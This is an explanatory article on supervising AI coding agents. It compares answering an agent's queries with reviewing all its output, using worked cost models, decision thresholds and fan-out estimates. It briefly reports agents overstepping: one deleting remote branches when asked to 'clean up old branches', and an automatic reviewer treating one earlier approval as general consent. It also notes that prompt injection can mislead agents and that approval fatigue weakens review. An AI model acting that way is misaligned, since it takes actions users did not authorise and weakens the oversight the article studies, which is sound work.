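# Asking a human supervisor versus reviewing every AI output

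## What it costs a supervisor to be asked and to check

People supervise AI systems in two main ways. The system can do most of its work alone and ask its supervisor when it is unsure, or the supervisor can check everything it produces. Both jobs take time, but the supervisor spends it on different things, and the gap between the two jobs widens as the system gets better at predicting what the supervisor wants. This choice has become common with the spread of agents, AI systems that use tools to act over several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished the task or needs input from a person.

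Take a developer whose coding agent makes 200 decisions in an eight-hour day. Some are tiny, like what to name a file. Others matter more: whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, which time zone decides when a day's sales end, whether to delete an old database table. Suppose that each decision leads to one action, and that on ten of the 200 the agent, left alone, would do something the developer doesn't want. Nobody knows in advance which ten. (All the figures for this developer are imaginary, and serve only to show where the time goes.)

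### One day under three arrangements

If the agent asks when in doubt, the developer might get 15 queries, which are questions or requests for a decision. The query rate, the share of decisions on which the agent asks, is then 7.5%. Suppose the agent would have got six of those decisions wrong without asking and nine right. Four other errors go through unreviewed because the agent had no doubts about them. Its coverage, the share of would-be errors on which it asks before acting, is therefore 60%. At two minutes an answer, the developer spends half an hour answering. If returning to other work takes four minutes each time, that adds another hour.

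If the developer approves every action instead, 200 requests arrive, about one every two and a half minutes. At 15 seconds each, they take 50 minutes, and the short gaps between them limit what else the developer can get done. All ten errors now come up for review. How many are stopped depends on the catch rate, which is the share of errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. A developer who has already clicked "allow" 130 times that day is probably not reading the next request very closely.

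The developer can instead leave the agent alone and read all the finished work in the evening. At a minute per decision, this takes three hours and 20 minutes, but the agent never interrupts the developer. Perhaps the developer finds seven of the ten errors. But if one of those seven is the deleted table, finding it in the evening may be too late.

Coverage depends on the agent and catch rate on the person, so the two arrangements fail in different ways. Even a more careful developer could not catch the four errors the agent never asked about. In full review, a person checks every output or action, before or after it takes effect, so how well it works does not depend on whether the agent can tell when a decision is beyond its ability. However, the developer also has to read the 190 decisions that were fine.

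### The cost of a query

When an agent asks a question, the developer has to notice it, work out what it is about, answer it, and then slowly find their place again in their other work. Interruption cost is the time and errors a query adds to that other work, beyond the time to answer. The agent may be idle in the meantime.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) count these costs separately: one for notifying the person, one for the answer, and one for every period in which a task stays unfinished. The separation matters because one cost can change without the others. An agent that finds the answer itself after asking can withdraw its question, which saves the person from answering, but the notification has already interrupted them. Waiting may delay the agent little if it has other things to do. The questions about the coupon and the time zone come from the paper's example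 of two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for the same person, though either might have gone on writing code that didn't depend on the answer. An agent that asks early, while it still has such work, loses less time, but the burden on the person is the same.

All this has to be weighed against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer before deciding. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent weighs that gain against the mental effort a question demands of the user. Doubt alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. Even if the agent can't predict which of two file names the developer would prefer, it shouldn't ask, because neither choice does any harm. But a small doubt about deleting the table can be reason enough to ask, because a mistaken deletion could do serious harm.

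The answers to some questions are also already available. Wang and colleagues point out that a software project's tests or issue history may settle what a program should do. Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle, and treats telling the two apart as part of the training problem. In its constitution for Claude, the company tells the model to ask when there is genuine ambiguity, and lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the ways of being annoying. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise described agents as expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

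### The cost of review

The time a supervisor spends reading grows with the amount of work to review, regardless of its quality. A developer who reads 200 decisions spends an evening on them whether ten are wrong or none are.

The demand on a supervisor's attention is harder to measure. A reviewer who has seen only correct work for an hour starts to expect it and reads less carefully. Worse, a reviewer who finds no errors can't tell whether there were none or whether they missed some. One remedy is to plant sentinel items, which contain known errors, to test or reward the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who misses three sentinel items out of ten probably misses real errors at a similar rate, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones.

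Checking also causes delay. Finished work can't be used until someone has reviewed it, and other work that depends on it may have to wait too. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes this problem in software companies, where code now arrives faster than people can review it. Checking each command as it comes causes delay during the work instead of after it. Vorwerck writes in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that the person approving becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run side by side. Anthropic published this collection of customer stories to promote an automatic substitute for such approvals.

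A supervisor can save time by spot-checking only a sample of outputs, but this reduces protection in proportion to the reading time saved. If the developer picks 20 of the 200 decisions at random, the sample will contain on average one of the ten errors. Random sampling is therefore a bad way to stop errors, although it is a reasonable way to estimate how often the agent makes them. Choosing the sample by risk works better. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) recommends spot-checking routine restructuring of code when the automatic tests pass, and reserving close reading for changes that alter behavior or would be hard to roll back. Danjou's company sells tools for merging code, so its customers gain from faster review, but the advice holds up where the tests are good. Where the tests are poor, the developer is guessing which changes are routine and which are risky.

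### Why approval prompts are a hybrid

An approval prompt is a request to allow one specific action, and a fixed rule triggers it regardless of how uncertain the agent is. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user sets these rules by choosing a mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each mode allows without approval. Manual mode allows only reading, and the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. The agent has a separate tool for asking the user questions, and no mode approves its use automatically.

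*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, makes the same division. One trigger fires when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, another when the action has irreversible side effects, and a further one when the agent is stuck in a loop. Only the first produces a query in the sense used here. The second produces an approval prompt even if the agent is certain.

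A prompt interrupts the developer just as a query does. The developer has to notice it, decide, and get back to what they were doing, and the agent waits in the meantime. But the prompts cover everything the rule names, as full review does, so most of them concern actions that were fine. A developer who approves all 200 actions is in effect doing a full review, one action at a time.

A fixed rule requiring human review doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. An agent that has misread its instructions with complete confidence won't ask its supervisor, and one that has fallen for a prompt injection, an attack through instructions hidden in a web page or file the agent reads, probably won't either. The rule stops both agents before they act, if the supervisor is paying attention.

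*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) notes that coding agents in production typically set approval requirements by category of tool, and repeats an old warning from human factors research that large numbers of confirmation prompts lead to alarm fatigue and automation bias, the habit of going along with what a machine proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools, likewise complain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies offer a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, so they have a reason to stress the failings of prompts, but the human factors warning is much older than their products.

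Users can reduce the number of approval prompts in two ways without handing approval to another model. They can grant lasting permission for routine tasks, an option in Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, or they can approve a whole plan at the start. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, which Anthropic introduced for tasks with dozens of actions, the user reads, edits and approves the intended steps before the agent begins. This replaces many small interruptions with one longer review, but that review can't cover anything unforeseen when the plan was made.

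### Before or after the action

Queries and approval prompts reach the supervisor before an action takes effect, while review can happen before or after. Reviewing afterwards is more convenient because the supervisor chooses when to do it and the agent doesn't have to wait, but it works only if somebody can still undo the error.

Much of what a coding agent does is easy to undo. Version control software keeps earlier states of the files, so the developer can inspect an edit later and reverse it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* therefore suggests encouraging the model to edit files and run tests freely, but to ask before it deletes files or branches, overwrites shared history, or does something other people will see, such as posting a comment or sending a message. Even an ordinary-sounding instruction can be dangerous. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked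 an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on the user's own machine, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server.

How easily a mistake can be undone depends partly on how soon someone catches it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that users have fewer chances to step in before actions take effect when agents work without input at every step. It gives the example of Lovable, an app-building service whose agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have kept out. The fault went unnoticed and ended up in more than 170 apps. Such code is easy to correct, but whatever strangers have read in the meantime can't be taken back. The imaginary developer whose agent picks the wrong time zone at nine in the morning faces a milder version of this problem. By evening, 40 other decisions may depend on that choice, and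 repairing them takes far longer than answering the agent's question would have.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that irreversible actions always warrant approval. That seems too strict, because a harmless one-line email is irreversible too. The guide also considers how far an action reaches beyond the user's own machine, what it costs, how new it is in that setting, and how sure the agent is of the user's intent. These factors help distinguish the email from the database table. An engineer at the software company Gusto, whom Vorwerck interviewed, makes a similar judgment by feel, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a plausible mistake would be. The engineer lets most work run without manual approval but verifies every call on production systems by hand.

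### What changes when the agent learns

An agent that learns its supervisor's preferences gets better at guessing what the supervisor would say. It may keep a note of past answers or draw conclusions from the supervisor's edits to its work. Once it has asked which time zone the sales report uses, it needn't ask again, and it may guess correctly for the next report too. Supervisors leave much of what it has to learn unstated. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a user who wants the model to stay in the current programming language but might not think to say so.

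Suppose that after some months the agent would get two decisions a day wrong instead of ten, and asks three times a day instead of 15. The developer's day then changes as follows.

| | At first | After some months |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be errors per day | 10 | 2 |
| Queries per day | 15 | 3 |
| Time lost to queries | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Prompts, if every action needs approval | 200 | 200 |
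| Time to read all finished work | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Reading time per error found, at a catch rate of 70% | 29 minutes | 143 minutes |

As the agent learns, it asks fewer questions, because it asks only when it lacks an answer. Learning hardly reduces the reading, because the developer has to read even correct work to find out that it is correct. The developer will have fewer corrections to write and may read a familiar style a little faster. Approval prompts don't become less frequent until somebody changes the rule. The last row also assumes that the developer stays as alert with two errors a day as with ten, which is optimistic.

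Queries still can't fully replace review, because the two also teach the agent different things. An answer to a query tells the agent about a case it already found doubtful. Only somebody who looks at work the agent didn't ask about can correct its confident mistakes, so an agent that learns only from queries may keep making them for a long time.

An agent can also infer too much from a single approval. When Anthropic examined the errors of its automatic reviewer, it found cases where the reviewer took a user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent, and commented that "one approval isn't a pattern". Consent to delete one test table is little evidence of consent to delete the next. Even preferences that the agent has learned well can go out of date through distribution shift, a change in the situations a system encounters. If the developer takes on a client in another country, the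 usual time zone becomes the wrong one, but the agent may not ask about it because it has been right for months.

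## Models of a single decision: ask, check or let it pass

### The value of an answer

An agent can estimate the value of an answer before it asks. It first finds the action that looks best now and calculates how well that action would turn out on average, given its current beliefs. Then it finds the best action for each answer the supervisor might give and averages how well those actions would turn out, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The second average minus the first is the value of information, and the agent should ask if this exceeds the penalty for asking.

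Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer's agent is 95% sure that nobody needs an old database table. Deleting a table that somebody still uses would lead to 300 minutes of repairs, while keeping a useless one would lead to 20 minutes of workarounds. Deleting the table therefore loses 15 minutes on average (5% of 300) and keeping it loses 19 (95% of 20), so the agent should delete it if it has no answer. An answer would let the agent choose correctly every time, saving an average of 15 minutes. If a query takes six minutes, the agent should ask.

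Now suppose that keeping a useless table wastes only five minutes. The agent should then keep the table, which wastes 4.75 minutes on average, because an answer would save less time than the query takes. A mistaken deletion would be just as bad as before, but the agent can safely keep the table without asking. An answer is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the supervisor said.

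The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so if the agent is wrongly 99.9% sure that nobody needs the table, it values the answer at only 18 seconds and doesn't ask.

### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's thresholds

The reasoning is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could leave a character unnamed when a guess was too risky. In 1970 Chow gave a general rule for this "reject option". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) should abstain when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting.

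Suppose there are two categories, and the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining. The program should choose the first category if its probability is above 80%, choose the second if it is below 20%, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

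This is the value-of-information rule for a case where every error carries the same loss and rejection gets the right answer at a fixed loss. A guess that is 70% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.3, so getting the right answer saves 0.3 on average, which is more than the 0.2 lost by rejecting. Like any such rule, it is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, separate thresholds for each category can give a better trade-off between mistakes and rejections.

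In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research extended this reasoning to LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

If LookOut can't ask the user, it needs only one threshold for deciding whether to act. Let B be the benefit of opening the calendar for a user who wants it, and C the harm of opening it for one who doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar exceeds C/(B + C). If the harm is three times the benefit, LookOut should act only when that probability is above 75%.

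The option of asking creates two thresholds. Suppose each outcome is scored from 0 to 1. Opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it open and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 1 if the user doesn't want it open and 0.5 if they do, since they can still open it by hand. Asking scores 0.9 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar open is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 90%, and open it above 90%.

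The range in which LookOut should ask depends heavily on how much a question disturbs the user. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.7, LookOut should ask only between 60% and 70%. If a question is worth less than about 0.67, it should never ask, however unsure it is. Horvitz similarly argued that the more absorbed the user is in something else, the more harm an unwanted action does, so the threshold for acting should be higher.

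Horvitz also looked for ways to avoid the choice. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It also gave users time to read a message before offering help, with the wait based on the message's length. Doing part of the job, or doing it later, can be better than a bad guess or a question. Users who didn't want to put numbers on the outcomes could set the two thresholds directly.

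### Value of information in language models

Dong and colleagues turned the full calculation into a procedure for language models. The model gives a probability to each possibility, for example to each of 15 diseases. It considers several closed questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each possibility, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

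The researchers tested it in four domains. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned one point. In medical diagnosis, it used real conversations between doctors and patients to choose among 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earned ten points. In flight booking, it received five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, the researchers removed details from the requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". Another model then scored how well the purchase matched the original request.

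The alternatives were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. With different settings, there were nine in all. The table compares the method with the best of the nine in each case, after subtracting a penalty for the questions asked. The games and the diagnoses share a score with a maximum of 20, which works out as ten animals plus one diagnosis.

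| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1: value of information | GPT-4.1: best alternative | Gemini 2.5 Flash: value of information | Gemini 2.5 Flash: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
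| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The method usually beats or comes close to the best alternative in each row. This is a hard comparison because the best alternative changed from row to row, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick. With GPT-4.1, it was 20 fixed questions in the first row and no questions in the last. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which is slightly generous given the narrow losses in the table.

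Two examples show that the advantage comes from matching the number of questions to the stakes. In an animal game with a one-point prize, the method stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident, because another question wasn't worth asking. A 90% confidence threshold would have kept the model asking until question 17. In a diagnosis, the same threshold would have stopped the model after nine questions with the wrong disease. Because ten points were at stake, the method continued to question 13, and the model changed its diagnosis.

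The method lost its advantage when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a separate test with Gemini, it led the best alternative by 0.34 points at a penalty of 0.01 and by 1.36 at 0.05, but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At the highest penalty, the best policy was never to ask, but the model still asked, probably because it overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate in diagnosis than in the animal game, which is worrying because mistakes were most serious in diagnosis.

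These models all take the penalty for asking a question as given. The researchers chose the values themselves and applied the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first. For a real supervisor, someone would have to measure the penalty.

### Comparing queries with full review

The models so far concern one decision at a time. But a supervisor has to choose between queries and full review for a whole day's decisions, without knowing which of them will go wrong. A simple formula for the average cost per decision lets the supervisor compare the two. The values below are invented and describe a slower reviewer than the developer in the earlier example.

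| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | time to review one decision | 2 minutes |
| p | probability that the agent would get a decision wrong | 5% |
| d | catch rate | 80% |
| L | loss from each missed error | 60 minutes |
| q | query rate | 10% |
| k | full cost of a query, including interruption cost | 8 minutes |
| s | coverage | 70% |

Under full review, the supervisor's work adds r to the loss on every decision. A share p of decisions is wrong, the supervisor misses a share 1 − d of those, and each miss adds L. The average loss per decision is therefore r + p(1 − d)L. If the agent asks instead, it sends a query on a share q of decisions, and each query adds k. It fails to ask about a share 1 − s of the decisions it would otherwise get wrong, and each of those adds L, so the average loss is qk + p(1 − s)L.

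Over 200 decisions, full review takes 400 minutes of reading and misses two of the ten errors, which add 120 minutes, for a total of 520. Asking takes 160 minutes for 20 queries and misses three errors, which add 180 minutes, for a total of 340. Letting everything pass would result in a total of 600 minutes.

Full review misses fewer errors, so it compares better as the loss from each missed error grows. The two methods are equally good when this loss is L = (r − qk) / (p(d − s)), which here is 240 minutes. Above that, full review is better. But the result depends on the small gap between the catch rate d and the coverage s, and supervisors rarely know either figure precisely. If the catch rate were 90%, full review would be better above 120 minutes. If it fell below the coverage of 70%, full review would take more time and miss more errors, so it would be worse however large the loss.

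The formula for asking assumes that an answered query settles the item correctly, which is optimistic because the same person misses one error in five when reviewing. If one answer in ten leaves the error in place, the break-even loss drops from 240 minutes to about 141. The value of k also assumes that the supervisor is free to answer, but questions from several agents may have to queue.

Nothing prevents the supervisor from combining the two, by answering queries and reviewing everything the agent didn't ask about. If the reviewer catches 80% of the remaining errors as well, the cost per decision is

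qk + (1 − q)r + p(1 − s)(1 − d)L.

In the example, the combination comes to 556 minutes, more than either method alone. But if each missed error adds more than 150 minutes, the combination takes less time than either method alone. This assumes that the reviewer does equally well on the errors that remain, but an error that the agent was confident about may look convincing to the reviewer too.

The formulas also give a rough idea of what happens as the agent learns. If p fell to 1% and nothing else changed, a missed error would have to cause a loss of more than 1,200 minutes for full review to be better than asking. That threshold would be even higher if the agent also asked less often.

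### Spot checks and Deming's rule

If a supervisor spot-checks a random share f of the decisions, the average time lost per decision, including checking, is fr + p(1 − fd)L. Both the time spent checking and the losses prevented grow in proportion to f, so the supervisor should check every decision if checking one is worth the time, and none otherwise. Checking is worth the time when p exceeds r/(dL), or about 4.2% in the example. With an error rate of 5%, full review is only slightly better than no review, and a 10% spot check saves only eight of the 600 minutes.

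W. Edwards Deming, a statistician best known for his work on quality in Japanese industry, gave manufacturers the same rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) recounts it from his book *Out of the Crisis*. A company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the final product if that part is defective. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower.

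In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit for 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so one mistake in 1,000 transactions was enough to justify checking them all.

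The rule assumes that a later test reveals every defective part and that the company knows how much each one will cost it. An agent's work may not meet these conditions, because some of its errors are never discovered, or are discovered only after they have harmed someone.

It also assumes a stable process. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, described a state of "statistical control", in which results vary only at random around a constant level, so a manufacturer can predict tomorrow's quality from today's. He insisted that factories reach this state only by removing one cause of trouble after another. Even a trend toward more uniform products shows that a process isn't yet in control. An agent that is learning, or has just received a new kind of task, isn't in statistical control either, so its past error rate is a poor guide to its future error rate.

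Even Deming's "no inspection" therefore includes enough checking to show that the process is still stable, as SPC for Excel stresses. Random spot checks can show this only if the sample is large enough. If an agent has a 5% error rate, a sample of 20 decisions will contain no errors 36% of the time. A sample of 100 will contain none less than 1% of the time, so 100 clean checks make a 5% error rate very unlikely. Both figures assume that the supervisor would spot every error.

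The inspection specialist Emmanuel Papadakis applied Deming's rule to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve a process until inspection became unnecessary, but in several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Supervisors who differ in how well they verify

The catch rate depends on how carefully supervisors choose to check and how good they are at it, but the formulas treat it as a fixed number. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. In this model, more checking effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker with high "verification reliability" catches more for the same effort. A worker who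 finds an error redoes the task by hand.

A worker who verifies well hands over the task and checks the result. One who verifies badly does the task by hand if they are quick at it and hands it over unchecked if they are slow. A tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from one of these choices to another, for much the same reason as in Deming's rule. The worker's payoff changes at a constant rate with the share of tasks they hand over, so the best share is always all or nothing.

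Workers choose what is best for themselves, but their employer usually loses more from an error than they do, so the employer can end up worse off even when everyone behaves rationally. Surprisingly, the quality of the work the employer gets can fall when a worker gets slightly better at verifying, or when the AI system becomes more capable. In both cases, the worker may start to hand over work to the AI that they still can't check well enough.

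In this model, full review also becomes less effective as an agent learns. The benefit of checking is proportional to the agent's error rate (p), so as errors become rarer, a rational worker puts less effort into checking and catches a smaller share of them (d). In the earlier example, full review would no longer be justified if d fell from 80% to below 70%. How far catch rates fall among real reviewers has to be measured by experiment.

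Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, the AI system alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the system in 39.5%. Working with the system took about a third less time than working alone. From these figures they calculate that the clinician detected only about 9% of the system's errors and, by their model, should work without it. But 36.8% and 39.5% differ by a single case, so the 9% only illustrates how to use the model.

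### Asking by doubt and asking by stakes

The value-of-information rule multiplies doubt by stakes, so an agent with almost no doubt may act without asking even when the stakes are very high. The alternative is to require approval for every high-stakes action.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a strict version of this for a future in which AI systems outperform people at practically every job and companies have strong incentives to let them run things. He suggested building these systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a transaction above a certain value. He called this a leash, though the system itself would enforce it.

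Before approving an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just click "OK". The system might need to teach them the background first and perhaps quiz them on it. This guards against approval fatigue, but makes each approval take much more time and effort.

In the earlier example, suppose that ten of the 200 decisions are consequential and each missed error in them loses 630 minutes, while a missed error in the other 190 loses 30. The average loss is still 60 minutes, so the total time lost is still 340 minutes if the agent asks only when in doubt. If it also asks about all ten consequential decisions, the total falls to about 318 minutes, provided the supervisor always decides correctly. But if each of those ten approvals takes 30 minutes of teaching and testing, the total rises to about 538 minutes. With these figures, a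 mistake would have to lose more than about 32 hours of work for such a thorough approval to be better than asking only when in doubt. Mistakes in Schulman's two examples could easily lose that much, but mistakes in most of a coding agent's decisions wouldn't.

The comparison changes if the agent is a poor judge of its own uncertainty. With a coverage of 30% instead of 70%, thorough approval would be worthwhile from about 14 hours. The worse an agent is at this judgment, the more actions should require approval regardless of its confidence. However, a stakes rule requires someone to define which actions are consequential, and an agent that enforces the rule on itself has to recognize those actions. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy might not ask under either rule.

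Schulman thought the idea challenging but feasible with the alignment techniques of 2023, and immediately useful as protection against phishing, for instance when an assistant is about to spend money or give a password to another site. He also called it deeply flawed. Approval slows things down, so there would be strong pressure to drop it. He was more concerned that regulators would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they ought to be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He expected every profession to seek similar protection, and society to lose many of the benefits of AI as a result.

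## Models of one supervisor shared by several agents

### Fan-out and neglect time

When questions from several agents have to queue for one supervisor, the number of agents matters as well as the cost of each query.

Research on robots produced a simple estimate of how many one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called it fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to set it going again:

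fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of its supervisor's time. While it works, the supervisor can deal with five others, so one person can run six agents. If the supervisor instead spends ten minutes checking every 20 minutes of work, there is time for only two others, so one person can run three agents.

Learning widens this gap. If each agent comes to need help only every 40 minutes, a supervisor who just answers questions can run 11 agents instead of six. But 40 minutes of work takes 20 minutes to check, so a supervisor who checks everything can still run only three.

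These numbers are upper limits. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula assumes no queues, a supervisor who is never idle while a robot waits, and attention that always goes to the robot that needs it. The formula also leaves no time for other work, since the supervisor in the example is busy every minute with six agents. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example should run four agents instead of six.

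Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits for attention to the interaction time in the formula. If each agent in the example waits six minutes before the supervisor turns to it, fan-out drops from six to three. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones, and including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds and made up most of the waiting time. An AI agent that sends a question alerts the supervisor, which should shorten such waits, but an agent that goes wrong without asking is just as easy to overlook as a drone.

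In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the estimate in races where people steered simulated robots through mazes. On average, people kept about 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, and about five of the robots that could plan a way around obstacles. The neglect times the researchers had measured in advance were too long, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. Each robot also seemed to take more effort when people ran more of them at once. When robots of one type moved slowly enough for people to run 4.4 at once instead of 1.6, the estimated effort per robot was about 40% higher. Olsen and Goodrich had expected this, and thought the main limit on fan-out was probably the effort of working out each robot's situation again. Better tools may ease that limit a little. In a user study of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating coding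 agents, people used 3.25 agents on average, up from 2.31.

### Searching, working or asking

Fan-out treats an agent's need for help as fixed, but an agent can sometimes find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues modeled the choice between asking the supervisor and looking for the answer. Each agent in their model has one task and lacks one piece of information. For instance, an agent that buys parts for a company may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. The records of earlier orders may contain it, and the agent may have other work to do in the meantime, such as comparing prices.

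In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of other work. The supervisor is available with a fixed probability and can then answer one question. A task is complete when the agent has finished the other work and obtained the missing information from the records or the supervisor. Each notification, answer, search and period of delay carries its own penalty, and the penalty for delay is larger for urgent tasks. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimize the expected total penalty.

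Every failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the records don't contain the answer. Let p now be the probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After n failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ⁿ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ⁿ).

An agent that has finished its other work can only search or wait. In the paper's example, p is 60%, α is 50%, and the supervisor is available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 each for an answer and a period of delay. The best policy for this agent has one threshold for when to ask and another for when to stop searching after asking.

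If a search succeeds after the agent has asked, it saves 3 in total, which covers the cost of the answer and an average wait of two periods. Another search costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The chance stays above that level until five searches have failed.

Before the agent asks, a successful search would also save the notification. The right moment to ask therefore depends on what a notification costs:

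| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds | Ask now if a notification costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 1% | 93.07 |

If the notification cost is 1.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while the supervisor is away. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search; if it is 8, after three; and if it is 60, after six. At 60, the agent searches once more than it would if a question were already waiting, because a 2% chance of avoiding the notification justifies another search.

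### Why asking more can cost less

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. In a simpler example, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. A notification costs 1, and the other costs and the supervisor's availability are as before. The table compares the expected total cost of three plans.

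| Plan | No other work left | One unit of other work left | Chance that the supervisor has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at once and never search | 4.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| Search, and ask only if that fails | 3.10 | 3.60 | 50% |
| Ask at once, search if the supervisor is away, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds | 3.30 | 3.55 | 75% |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before it asks, because otherwise it may only be waiting. An agent with work left should ask immediately. If the supervisor is there, the agent gets its answer while it works, whereas a search would use up a period of work.

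If an agent can't withdraw a question, asking means giving up the search, so an agent with work left should search first, at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, it should ask first, which lowers the cost to 3.55. The supervisor then gets a notification every time instead of half the time, and has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. The extra notifications and answers add 0.75 to the cost, but finishing sooner with fewer searches saves 0.80.

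A saving of 0.05 is small, but the pattern is common. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting they tried, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. In 19% to 40% of the settings, it also increased the number of answers the supervisor gave. One more unit of other work increased the number of answers in at least 88% of the settings. A low query rate alone therefore does not show that agents are using their supervisor's time well.

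The model keeps p fixed, but an agent that saves its supervisor's answers would gradually improve its records. If p rose from 50% to 60% in the example, even the agent with work left should search first. The chance that the supervisor has to answer would then fall from 75% to 40%, so a small improvement in the records can spare the supervisor nearly half the answers.

### Which question to answer first

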